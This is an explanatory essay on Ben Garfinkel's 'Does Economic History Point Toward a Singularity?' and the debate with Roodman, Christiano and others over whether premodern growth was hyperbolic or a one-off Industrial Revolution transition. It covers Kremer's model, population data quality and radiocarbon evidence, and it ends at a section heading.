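# Ben Garfinkel's "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" and the dispute over hyperbolic growth

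## The hyperbolic view of economic history that Garfinkel set out to test

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, posted a short summary of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2020, with a link to the full essay in a long Google document. In this informal write-up of a hobby project, Garfinkel asked whether the growth rate of the world economy is likely to hold steady, rise sharply or fall back toward zero over the next few centuries. He found very little empirical support for the view that growth has sped up in step with the size of the economy throughout the period since the invention of farming. A one-off change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

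Garfinkel tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that from the start of farming until the 20th century, the growth rate of total output tended to rise in proportion to output. The claim comes from Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), a classic paper in growth economics. Total output can grow even if output per person doesn't. If the world's population doubles and everyone stays as poor as before, total output doubles, and for most of history output grew in roughly that way. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, usually treated the hypothesis as evidence that growth would accelerate again. If the trend had never paused, growth rates would have become infinite early in this century.

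### How a growth curve reaches infinity

One equation covers both ordinary and hyperbolic growth:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the quantity that is growing, such as gross world product (GWP, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year), s is a constant, and B is the scale exponent. If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on size and growth is exponential, so an economy growing at 3% a year keeps doubling about every 23 years. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling of the economy doubles its growth rate if B = 1, and raises it by a little under half if B = 0.55.

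Any positive B sends the curve to infinity at a finite date. The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the size, so the equation amounts to dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). Starting from a size y₀, its solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks as time passes, and y becomes infinite when the bracket hits zero. That happens at t = 1/(s × B × y₀^B). Since s × y₀^B is simply today's growth rate, the time left is

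1 / (B × current growth rate)

At 3% growth this gives about 33 years for B = 1 and about 61 years for B = 0.55. When B = 1, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8, the next about 4, and infinitely many doublings fit inside 33 years. No real economy can do this, so the equation must stop describing the world by the date of the singularity.

### The 1960 population forecast

The best-known attempt to date such a singularity used population rather than output. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that most animals compete for limited resources, so crowding slows their growth, but people can communicate and join forces against nature, so larger numbers may speed up theirs. Their best fit has a B of about 1.01, typically misses the data by about 7%, and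 reaches infinity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

The formula did well for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, said it began to fail around 1993. It gives about 27 billion people for 2020, while the actual population only recently passed 8 billion. The formula failed because people chose to have fewer children, which it did not allow for. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was then, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

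### Kremer's theory

Kremer offered an economic explanation for why growth should depend on size, which a fitted curve does not provide. His explanation is the main reason to take the hyperbolic view seriously.

The theory starts from the fact that any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough, though only one at a time can use a particular plough. Inventing the plough takes the same effort however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can share them. Better technology then raises what a given amount of land and labour can produce. In a Malthusian economy, the extra output feeds more children, and population grows until income per person is back near subsistence. The larger population has still more ideas, so the next round goes faster.

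The algebra is short. Let A stand for the level of technology and P for population, and hold land fixed. If landowners' share of output is one third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, output is A × P^(2/3) and income per person is A × P^(−1/3). The Malthusian assumption keeps income per person constant, so A must rise in proportion to P^(1/3). Put the other way round, population grows three times as fast as technology. For the production of ideas, Kremer takes a general form from the economist Charles Jones:

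dA/dt = a × P^λ × A^φ

The constant a sets how productive each person is at research. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra people add to the flow of ideas. It equals 1 if twice the people have twice the ideas, and less if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discovery: it is positive if old inventions help with new ones, and negative if the easy discoveries come first and leave the hard ones. Dividing by A gives technology's growth rate, a × P^λ × A^(φ−1). Replacing A with P^(1/3) then gives the result:

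population growth rate ∝ P^(λ − (1−φ)/3)

So B = λ − (1−φ)/3 for both population and output, because the two move together while income per person is constant. Kremer's simplest version sets both λ and φ to 1, which makes B equal to 1, the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. If existing knowledge neither helps nor hinders research (φ = 0), B falls to two thirds and growth is still hyperbolic. With λ = 1, the acceleration disappears only when φ drops to −2. That is far below Kremer's value but may be plausible, since Garfinkel found that with newer data on one key parameter, the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth, depending on the method of estimation.

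Kremer tested the theory on world population estimates from one million BC to 1990. When he let the exponent take any value, he estimated it at 1.03 (standard error 0.08) for the whole series and 1.22 (standard error 0.11) for the data up to 1960. The acceleration also seems to begin long before steam power. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. Garfinkel disputes the reliability of these numbers.

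A long time series cannot show which way causation runs, since technological progress might have sped up for other reasons and made population grow faster. So Kremer turned to a natural experiment. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people mean more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them. In 1500 the Old World did lead, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The odds of five regions falling into this order by chance are 1 in 120.

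This is probably the best evidence for the link from people to ideas, and it doesn't require estimates of ancient growth rates. But it covers only five cases, which differ in climate and soil as well as size. When Kremer calibrated the model to the Old World, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, against an estimated 0.36. The comparison supports a positive effect of population on technology but provides little information about the value of B.

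Kremer's fuller model also allows for the fertility decline that made the 1960 forecast wrong. Because births can respond only so fast, income per person starts to rise once technology improves faster than population can keep up. At high incomes people have fewer children, so population growth peaks and then falls. If φ equals 1, technological progress can still keep accelerating for as long as population grows. If φ is below 1, which Jones thought more plausible, progress eventually settles to a steady pace tied to population growth. Someone can therefore fully accept Kremer's account of the past without expecting a singularity.

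### Roodman's forecast for output

The case for a singularity in output cannot rely on the Malthusian link. David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful version of this case a few months before Garfinkel's essay, and set it out for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, but growth in total output has slowed much less. Roodman also thinks output is a better measure of the world's capacity to innovate than population is.

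Standard growth models, following Robert Solow, settle into steady growth because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. Roodman instead let output be reinvested in every input, including technology. He illustrated the effect with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Suppose that over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much output to reinvest, each input gains four units in the next generation, rising from two to six, and output reaches 36. Growth has sped up, from fourfold in the first generation to ninefold in the second.

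The companion technical paper, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, argues that this tendency holds even if ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated how fast research productivity has fallen in the United States since 1930. Their estimate corresponds to a φ of about −2.1, just low enough to bring B below zero in Kremer's formula. In Roodman's broader model, the same data imply a value of about −3 for the comparable parameter, and explosive growth requires only a value above −9. The results differ because in Roodman's model a richer economy can spend more on research even if its population doesn't grow.

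Roodman then fitted the growth equation to history with random shocks built in. In rough form, the growth rate at each moment is s × y^B, plus a constant for depreciation, plus a shock. The shocks have lasting effects. A plague shrinks the economy, which then grows more slowly, and an invention may arrive a thousand years late as a result. Kremer's regressions had only added an error to each period's growth. Roodman used mathematics from finance to track how each shock affects later growth, so the model produces a range of possible histories.

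The data run from 10,000 BCE, when Roodman puts GWP at $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The preferred fit gives B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. In projections from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the chance that it never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. That last figure assumes the equation is right and will stay right, so it has little bearing on what will happen.

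Roodman's forecast of 2047 starts from the economy's current size and takes the growth rate from the fitted curve. The simple sum above uses the current growth rate instead, and for B = 0.55 and 3% growth it would point to about 2080. Roodman's date is earlier because actual growth has lagged the curve since 1960. Leaving the shocks aside, a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 would be growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual output had doubled since 2000, or grown by less than 4% a year. In effect, the forecast assumes that the world economy returns at once to its long-run trend, and that the slower growth of recent decades carries no information about the next decade.

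The estimate is fairly robust in other respects. When Roodman raised or lowered all the GWP figures, by a factor of about 2.7 for the oldest and by very little for the newest, the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. Extending the series back a million years gave 2041 or 2060, depending on how many data points from after 1950 he included. These checks cover ancient figures that are consistently too high or consistently too low, but not a series with the wrong shape. The choice of method also matters. Applied to population, Roodman's model gives a B about half the size of Kremer's.

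Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the singularity as a sign that the model omits something that must start to matter before that date. In the equation, for example, new inventions reach the whole world instantly, but in reality they take time to spread. People also change how much they save and invest when circumstances change, and the Earth receives only so much usable energy. When Roodman gave a simulated economy a natural resource that growth could deplete, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could shoot up or crash. He adds that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another large but finite economic explosion, most plausibly caused by AI. The technical paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 but is still dated June 2020, so its forecast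 does not account for anything since then.

An exponent of 0.55 contradicts the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis as Garfinkel worded it, since "in proportion" means B = 1, yet it still leads to a singularity. Roodman raised this in a comment on the essay, arguing that the test should be whether B is above zero. Garfinkel agreed, and explained that the document had started out testing B = 1 and had switched only partly to B > 0, which left it confusing in places. Garfinkel added that someone fitting these curves to extrapolate the trend should use all the data, including modern figures. But Garfinkel was more interested in whether Kremer's theory explains the Industrial Revolution. Modern figures are of little use for that, because every rival theory is also meant to explain why growth took off, while only Kremer's predicts that growth was already speeding up over the thousands of years before.

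## What the data on premodern growth can show

Nobody measured the world's output before modern times. In a Malthusian economy output and population rise together, so both sides of the dispute test the hyperbolic view on estimates of past population. Garfinkel's first objection is that these estimates are mostly guesses.

### Where the population figures come from

Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. He said the figures before 200 BC were based on archaeological and anthropological evidence. Garfinkel tried to trace them back further, and reports in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's seven data points from 10,000 to 400 BC all seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

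Other reviewers agree that the figures are poor. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry 2023) describes the method behind all six of the main datasets as educated guesswork, though it draws partly on notes by Garfinkel and Roodman. McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for the period before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, by the economic historian Guinnane, calls the pre-1500 figures little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy, which makes their figures a poor test of any theory that links the two.

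The datasets broadly agree, mainly because their compilers copied from one another. Newberry considers a database called HYDE the best available, yet finds it essentially identical to the *Atlas* until the mid-20th century. Kremer repeated his regressions on three other series, by Edward Deevey, John Durand and Colin Clark, and found the same relationship. But Durand mostly tabulated other people's estimates, and he gave most of Clark's figures the lowest grade, meaning that Clark had assumed a growth rate instead of using data from the time and place. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, points out that Deevey assumed that both the area people occupied and their density within it kept rising, which produces accelerating growth by construction.

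Kremer anticipated some of this. He argued that McEvedy and Jones seem to have pictured population rising after big inventions and then levelling off, so they are unlikely to have built a hyperbola into their numbers. He also argued that random errors should bias the results against the theory. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. This point is fair and also applies to Garfinkel's regressions, because noisy data will tend to give a low B even if the true B is high.

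### Garfinkel's regressions

Garfinkel ran the test on these figures anyway and reported the results in comments under his post. He fitted the growth equation to population from 10,000 BC onward, adding one data point at a time to see how the estimate of B changed. B was not significantly above zero until roughly 1750, though it was significantly below 1. For data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

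The gaps between Kremer's dates range from ten to 5,000 years, and the long ones arguably deserve more weight. When Garfinkel weighted each gap by its length, B became significantly positive for most of the period. But this was mostly due to the gap between 10,000 and 5000 BC, when farming was just beginning. Without that gap, B was again not significantly above zero until about the Industrial Revolution.

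In Kremer's table, population rose from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 BC and 5000 BC, or by 0.0045% a year. It then grew by 0.071% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.075% a year from AD 1 to 1700. Growth therefore barely accelerated after 5000 BC, and the doubling after AD 1 that Kremer reported comes almost entirely from the slow first 5,000 years. If population had followed a hyperbola with B = 0.55 through the same sizes, it would have grown about four times as fast after AD 1 as in the five millennia before.

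Kremer, by contrast, found in his weighted regressions that population significantly predicts its own growth in every sample that ends after 4000 BC. But his samples begin a million years ago, so these all include the change from foraging to farming, while Garfinkel's begin with farming. Kremer also thought it unsurprising that a search through subsamples of noisy data would turn up some with no significant effect.

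Roodman's objection that the test should be B > 0, not B = 1, matters a lot here. An interval of −0.2 to 0.5 rules out B = 1 but not hyperbolic growth with a smaller B, and its upper end is close to Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel had kept the stricter test partly because the radiocarbon graphs are too crude to reveal a small positive B, though he thought they might barely distinguish 0 from 1.

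Garfinkel also accepted Roodman's complaint that he had never stated what result would support the hypothesis. He proposed that, given accurate data from 5000 BC to 1700 and a realistic model of random shocks, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5. His regressions used simple normal errors, so Roodman's method might give a different answer. He added that the regressions had little effect on his views because the data are so bad.

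### How a single step can pass for a hyperbola

Kremer found a B of about 1 using the whole record, including the modern period. Garfinkel replied that nearly any series with one large, lasting rise in growth will give a positive B. Four invented data points illustrate this. Growth is 0.05% a year at the two smaller population sizes and 1% a year at the two larger ones.

| Population (billions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on the fitted curve |
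|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.28% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.3% |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of population and growth gives an estimate for B of about 1.1, close to Kremer's result. Yet growth doesn't depend on population size at all before or after the step. Only data from before the step can distinguish the two explanations, which is why Garfinkel cared so much about the years before 1700.

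Roodman thought this went too far, because a regression produces errors as well as a slope, and those errors should look random if the model is right. In the invented example they do not, since the fitted curve is three times too high just before the step and almost four times too low just after it. With more data points, a standard test would detect that pattern. Kremer ran such tests, and Roodman said that Garfinkel had not dealt with them in his criticism.

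The results of those tests were mixed. The Durbin–Watson statistic is near 2 when each error is unrelated to the one before, and lower when neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign. In Kremer's two regressions on the full sample it was 1.10 and 0.84. Kremer suspected a break around 200 BC, and suggested the settlement of new land, biological evolution or chance as explanations. A simpler explanation is that the *Atlas* changes method at that date, from archaeological inference to adding up regional figures based largely on historical records. A test for a break at 1800 found none in the full sample, but could find one if the data stopped in 1960. Kremer thought it plausible that people became more productive at research around 1800.

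In a preliminary draft written 13 years before Garfinkel's essay, Birchenall also found that the hyperbolic fit depends heavily on the modern data points. He noted that three constant growth rates fit the record very well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago and 0.7% since then.

### Running the growth rate backward

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who debated the essay with Garfinkel in the comments, thought regressions on yearly growth rates were too sensitive to noise and preferred to compare dates far apart. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have multiplied by 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, over the previous 10,000 years. Since Kremer's figure for AD 1 is 170 million, there would have been only about 13,000 people in the world in 10,000 BC. Estimates for that date are uncertain, but not uncertain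 enough to allow a population that small, so growth must have been slower for much of the earlier period.

But this calculation raises any error in the estimate of growth after AD 1 to roughly the sixth power. In Kremer's table, population grows 3.6-fold between AD 1 and 1700, not fivefold, which cuts the implied earlier growth from 13,000-fold to about 1,800-fold. Christiano acknowledged that if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the implied growth over the previous 10,000 years falls to about 100-fold, which is far more believable. Kremer's figures put the actual growth over those 10,000 years at about 42-fold.

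A fairly small error in the AD 1 figure could even reverse the result. Kremer puts the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. If the true AD 1 figure was 50% higher, at 255 million, then population grew more slowly in the following 1,500 years than in the preceding 10,000. Christiano thought an error of twofold or more quite plausible, and provisionally accepted that the data can't show whether growth sped up between the two periods.

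Christiano and Garfinkel still disagreed about how much this matters, partly because they had different ideas of when growth speeds up. Another commenter explained that if accelerations are equally likely in any century, every century of data deserves equal weight, and about 98% of the years between 10,000 BC and 1990 fall before 1700. Christiano instead expected growth to speed up after some number of doublings, regardless of how long they take. By Kremer's figures, population doubled about ten times over the whole period, with three of those doublings after 1700. The years from 10,000 to 5000 BC make up two fifths of the period but contain only a third of one doubling. A long flat stretch in early history is therefore strong evidence against steady acceleration if every century gets equal weight, but very weak evidence on Christiano's view.

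Christiano estimated that changes between 10,000 BC and 1500 made up perhaps a sixth of all the evidence. He thought losing those data removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but did not provide evidence against it.

### Radiocarbon and genetic evidence

Archaeologists can estimate population changes without relying on the *Atlas*. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other remains, which can be radiocarbon dated. Each date has a margin of error, so researchers spread it over a range of years and add up all the dates from a region. They also correct for older remains being more likely to have decayed. They use the total for each period to estimate the population's size relative to other periods, but it doesn't give the number of people.

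Garfinkel worked from published graphs and summary statistics because he found the population curves hard to recreate from the underlying dates. Most of the graphs show a large, concentrated spike in growth, which the original researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming in the region. In many of them, population then stays flat or declines. Average growth over the few thousand years around a spike was about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500. This pattern looks more like separate bursts than a gradual acceleration. Roodman called this analysis his favourite part of the essay and agreed that farming may have brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

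Christiano found these graphs less convincing. The spikes come at different times and have different supposed causes, and individual runs looked much like these graphs when he simulated random but steadily accelerating growth. He also doubted that radiocarbon dates can track population while people are changing how they live and what they make, as they do when they take up farming. Garfinkel couldn't rule out that researchers had dated "intensive" farming by looking for the population surge. He gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost totally uninformative on this question.

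The most precise radiocarbon result fits neither side of the dispute well. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, their population grew by about 0.041% a year, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same long-run rate, as did Australia's population. If this is right, farming didn't permanently raise the growth rate, which undermines both the idea of an agricultural step and Garfinkel's reading of the spikes.

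This finding also counts against the hyperbolic view. At 0.041% a year, a population grows about 18-fold in 7,000 years. Under the hyperbolic model with B = 0.55, its growth rate should have risen nearly fivefold over that time. But Zahid and colleagues did not fit a hyperbola for comparison, and the population often strayed from the exponential trend. It could grow or shrink more than ten times as fast as the long-run average for about a century at a time. Several of the largest spikes were probably artefacts of converting radiocarbon measurements into calendar years.

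Their main outside check was a set of global population estimates that also gave about 0.04%. The compilers of HYDE produced this set, so it shares the weaknesses of the *Atlas*. Growth must have been slower than this, on average, at some earlier time, because running 0.04% growth backward from a billion people in 1800 leaves only a few individuals 50,000 years ago, when the real population was larger.

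Garfinkel expected a more rigorous analysis by Alex Lintz to supersede most of what he had written on archaeology. Lintz's analysis, written up as a master's thesis, supported Garfinkel's view. It found that population jumped a few times, stagnated for long periods and showed no clear overall pattern until the past few hundred years. In China, population seems to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began. Lintz warned that he had rushed much of the work. Newberry later concluded that archaeological remains can support some estimates for particular regions and times, but are too patchy for global estimates over many millennia. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also found the ancient data too uncertain to show whether growth accelerated steadily or in a step.

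Garfinkel had also hoped to use genetic data, but gave up after a commenter explained what they measure. Geneticists estimate the *effective* population size, which reflects how much genetic diversity a population has kept. For humans it is on the order of 10,000, far below the actual number of people, and the two can move in opposite directions. If a tribe with better farming wipes out a distant tribe and fills its land, the total population may grow quickly while diversity collapses. Ancient DNA suggests that such replacements were common. Other researchers have used genetic data to study whether farming sped up population growth, but Zahid and colleagues describe their answers as contradictory.

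### Whether Kremer's model still implies acceleration

Researchers can also measure the parameters of Kremer's model without using the population record, then calculate the growth they imply. Garfinkel's finding that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth rests on this approach. Kremer's equations show why the estimation method matters.

In the model, B = λ − (1 − φ)/3. Kremer also uses a result from Charles Jones: if the number of people producing ideas grows at a steady rate n, technology ends up growing at the rate g = λn/(1 − φ). Combining the two gives

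B = λ × (1 − n/(3g))

So growth in a Malthusian economy is hyperbolic only if technology improves more than a third as fast as the number of people producing ideas. Kremer counted everyone in the advanced economies as a potential inventor. Their population grew by about 1% a year and their productivity by 2%, so with λ = 1, φ is 0.5 and B is 0.83. But the number of professional researchers has grown much faster than the population, so counting only researchers gives a larger n and a lower φ. If n is more than three times g, B is negative. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues makes B slightly negative.

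The result depends just as much on the share of output that goes to landowners, which is where the 3 in the formula comes from. Kremer also considers a version of the model with capital, and gives the example of a land share of one tenth instead of one third. The threshold for φ then drops from −2 to −9, and with the Bloom estimate of −2.1, B is about 0.7. The model loses hyperbolic growth only if the returns to research diminish steeply and land's share of output is large. Coefficient Giving similarly concludes that models of this kind predict accelerating growth unless the returns to research diminish very steeply. All of these estimates of φ come from modern economies, and nobody knows whether the same value held for farmers in 3000 BC.

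## Whether the Industrial Revolution continued a trend or broke one

The population data are too poor to settle the dispute, so it depends on which account of the Industrial Revolution is more plausible before considering the data. Garfinkel described two accounts in an addendum to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. In the "stable dynamics" account, growth from the beginning of farming to the 20th century worked much as Kremer described, and the Industrial Revolution continued a long, uneven rise in growth rates. In the "phase transition" account, the way growth works changed over a few centuries, because a barrier fell, the economy passed a tipping point or a new feedback loop began.

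Garfinkel leans toward explaining the Industrial Revolution as a phase transition, though he admits the idea is vague and inelegant. He considers it at least about as plausible as noisy hyperbolic growth, but not necessarily much more plausible.

### The case for a phase transition

As far as Garfinkel could tell, most prominent economic historians favour something like a phase transition, and Joel Mokyr uses that term. In Mokyr's account, earlier inventions such as the water mill and the printing press often transformed an industry, but then progress slowed or stopped. After about 1760, advances in cotton, iron and steam kept leading to further advances. Mokyr attributes this to feedback between practical and scientific knowledge, which became strong enough to sustain itself.

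Another historian, Robert Allen, describes step by step how a transition might happen. In a Malthusian economy, labour is so cheap that machines to replace it rarely pay. But growing trade in the early modern period set off a boom in England, especially in textiles, that made wages there unusually high. England also had large, accessible coal reserves, and people were already burning coal in place of wood. With expensive labour and cheap energy, a coal-burning machine that saved labour could be profitable in England but not elsewhere. Jobs in trade and manufacturing had also raised literacy and numeracy, which helped people develop the new technology. The machines raised productivity and wages, which made it worthwhile to invent more of them. Trade had started this growth but could not have sustained it alone; invention now drove it, and it spread to other countries.

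Allen's account, unlike Kremer's, explains why the revolution began in Britain. Britain had a tiny share of the world's people and had recently been an economic backwater. China had about 30 times as many people and was similarly advanced, yet historians usually find negligible technological progress there in the same period. Kremer's theory concerns the whole world, so it doesn't strictly require the largest country to industrialise first. But the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Garfinkel cites, argues that if scale caused modern growth, it should also explain when and where that growth began.

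Size doesn't explain the large differences in growth between modern countries either. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, and the main reason is the difference in their institutions. Similar barriers might have held back every country before the Industrial Revolution and only some countries after it. The comparison is good evidence that barriers other than size can hold growth down for decades, but weaker evidence that such a barrier fell around 1800.

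Economists have also built formal models that produce transitions. In a common type, farming and industry exist side by side, and industry overtakes farming once technology is mature enough, which raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Roodman lists more than a dozen papers that model the great transitions, most with two such ways of producing. Garfinkel doesn't necessarily believe any particular model, and the models show only that a transition is possible.

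Finally, Garfinkel thinks that different things drove growth before and after the Industrial Revolution. Going by his memory of one economic history of China, much of the country's growth between AD 200 and 1800 came from new crops, reclaimed land and better markets, and comparatively little from better machines or methods. If that was typical, Kremer's model overstates the role of invention in premodern growth. Farming also needs fertile land, so doubling the workers and tools on the same fields brings much less than double the harvest. And before the Industrial Revolution, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water supplied some power, but nobody could store or transport it, so a waterwheel could only drive machinery next to it. Fossil fuels removed much of this limit.

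Roodman replied that economists use "technology" for anything that lets a society get more from the same inputs, including its institutions and culture. More people can mean more societies trying different arrangements, which others can copy. On this definition, better markets count as technology, so Kremer's theory covers them. Garfinkel doubted that institutions change mainly by accumulating ideas. He also gave an extreme example that he admitted was unfair, in which the world of 10,000 BC has today's population, on a larger Earth if necessary. If the easy discoveries come first, the theory predicts that those hunter-gatherers would soon be progressing much faster than the modern world does. Roodman's broad definition lets him answer the objection about China's markets, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any cause of growth then counts as an idea.

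### The argument from simplicity

Christiano took Garfinkel to be comparing Roodman's hyperbolic model with a series of three exponentials, one each for foraging, farming and industry. Leaving random shocks aside, the hyperbola has three adjustable numbers (a starting size, s and B), while the three exponentials have six (a starting size, three growth rates and two dates at which growth changes). A model with more adjustable numbers tends to fit better even if it is wrong. Supporters of the three exponentials also have to spread their confidence over many possible rates and dates, so any one combination starts out less likely. Christiano therefore thought that continuous but noisy acceleration should be the default.

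Christiano also suspected that people take the three-exponential model seriously only because of a folk belief that farming and industry arrived abruptly. He thought Garfinkel couldn't rely on that belief after dismissing the old population figures as much the same kind of guesswork.

Garfinkel called this a good and fair point. He agreed that the historians' evidence is far from great and that they disagree about many things. But their accounts, the contrast between modern and premodern economies, and the differences between countries together carried at least as much weight with him as simplicity did. He also distrusted simplicity in cases like this one, because he expected that when a hyperbola fits a recent jump in growth, the cause is usually a one-off change. This is only a hunch, since he gave no count of such cases.

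Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about what a long list of differences between premodern and modern economies implies. Garfinkel had listed seven features of premodern farming economies, including their dependence on plants for energy, slow transport, mass poverty and the near absence of scientific research. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden change less likely. If seven separate factors affect growth and each changes at its own time, growth will speed up gradually. It will speed up suddenly only if something makes them all change together.

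Garfinkel answered that he could believe the changes coincided without knowing why, and that historians often describe them as a chain reaction. He conceded that their explanations are never quite satisfying. Christiano found it reasonable to say that the changes coincided for unknown reasons, but pointed out that the dispute is about whether they coincided. Christiano's logic seems right. The list shows that modern economies are very different from premodern ones, but it is little evidence of how quickly one turned into the other.

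### Growth after 1500

The data are better after 1500, and they show growth speeding up well before steam power mattered. By Kremer's numbers, world population grew by about 0.06% a year between AD 1 and 1500, and by about 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700. Christiano said that three exponentials fit this period terribly and that continuous acceleration clearly describes it.

Garfinkel didn't think the period could show whether the Industrial Revolution continued a trend or broke one. Even a real transition might not look like a clean switch from one exponential to another, especially in world totals, because new methods reach different countries at different times. He was confident that growth was far faster between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but not about the exact shape of the curve. He recalled that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed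 by up to 15%.

The period also begins with the arrival of maize, potatoes and other American crops in the Old World, which historians consider a major cause of the population surge that followed. Garfinkel regards this as a fluke that hides the underlying pattern, but allows that one could also see it as a result of technological progress, since European ships brought the crops.

Christiano replied that if conditions before the supposed tipping point had already caused a great acceleration, that acceleration was mostly what he wanted to understand and forecast. This is a problem for Allen's account, which begins with such an acceleration. Allen can explain why growth continued after 1800, but he needs the expansion of trade to explain why it sped up earlier. Garfinkel agreed that coal mattered little before the 19th century, so it can't explain the earlier acceleration.

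Christiano also objected that the phase-transition reading predicts less with each complication. If revolutions can happen at any time and take any shape, the reading implies only that growth sometimes accelerates and may do so again. Garfinkel thought this degree of ignorance might be justified. The alternative to hyperbolic growth that he finds most likely is irregular growth in each era under a rough upper limit, rather than a series of exponentials. This account fits the messy record easily, mostly because it rules out few patterns of growth.

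### Whether China was close to industrialising

One commenter argued that the hyperbolic view is incompatible with what historians know about the "great divergence", the period when Europe pulled ahead of Asia. If the Industrial Revolution continued a trend, someone in AD 500 with excellent data should have been able to predict it. But early modern China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire were economically advanced, and none seemed to be on the way to industrialising.

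Another commenter, who had worked on growth models like Roodman's, thought China would probably have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe. China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, after a period when it was already growing fast by historical standards.

Garfinkel attributed much of China's 18th-century population surge to American crops. Maize and sweet potatoes grow on poor, steep land unsuitable for rice or wheat, and migrants moved into the hills to plant them. There was little sign of faster innovation. By one set of estimates, China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. According to Mokyr, most historians believe that most Chinese industry in 1800 still used technology much like that of the Song dynasty, which ended in 1279. The population had also boomed under the Song, doubling in two centuries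 by McEvedy and Jones's figures, but that boom faded. Garfinkel saw the 18th-century surge as another boom of this kind, made larger by the new crops, though he warned that hindsight could be misleading everyone here.

The other commenter accepted that the surge looked like a blip, but didn't think this counted against steady acceleration. They argued that a delay of 500 years is ordinary random variation over thousands of years, and that China might well have been innovating rapidly again after 500 or 1,000 years. A simple pattern can also hold despite many chance events. Someone else in the thread noted that the exact dates of electricity and computers seem to depend heavily on chance, yet overall growth has been remarkably steady since the Industrial Revolution.

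Roodman's model leaves a great deal to chance. Garfinkel recalled that when Roodman reran it from 10,000 BC with the fitted parameters, growth took off before AD 1 in roughly a quarter of the runs. The model probably still understates the role of chance, because it treats each doubling as independent, whereas in reality one stagnant period makes another more likely.

With this much randomness, Britain's lead over China doesn't contradict the hyperbolic view. But a theory that allows industrialisation to come a thousand years earlier or later explains very little about its timing. Historians would still have to explain why it began in Britain around 1800, and one of their accounts could be right even if the long-run trend is real.

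### Hanson's growth modes

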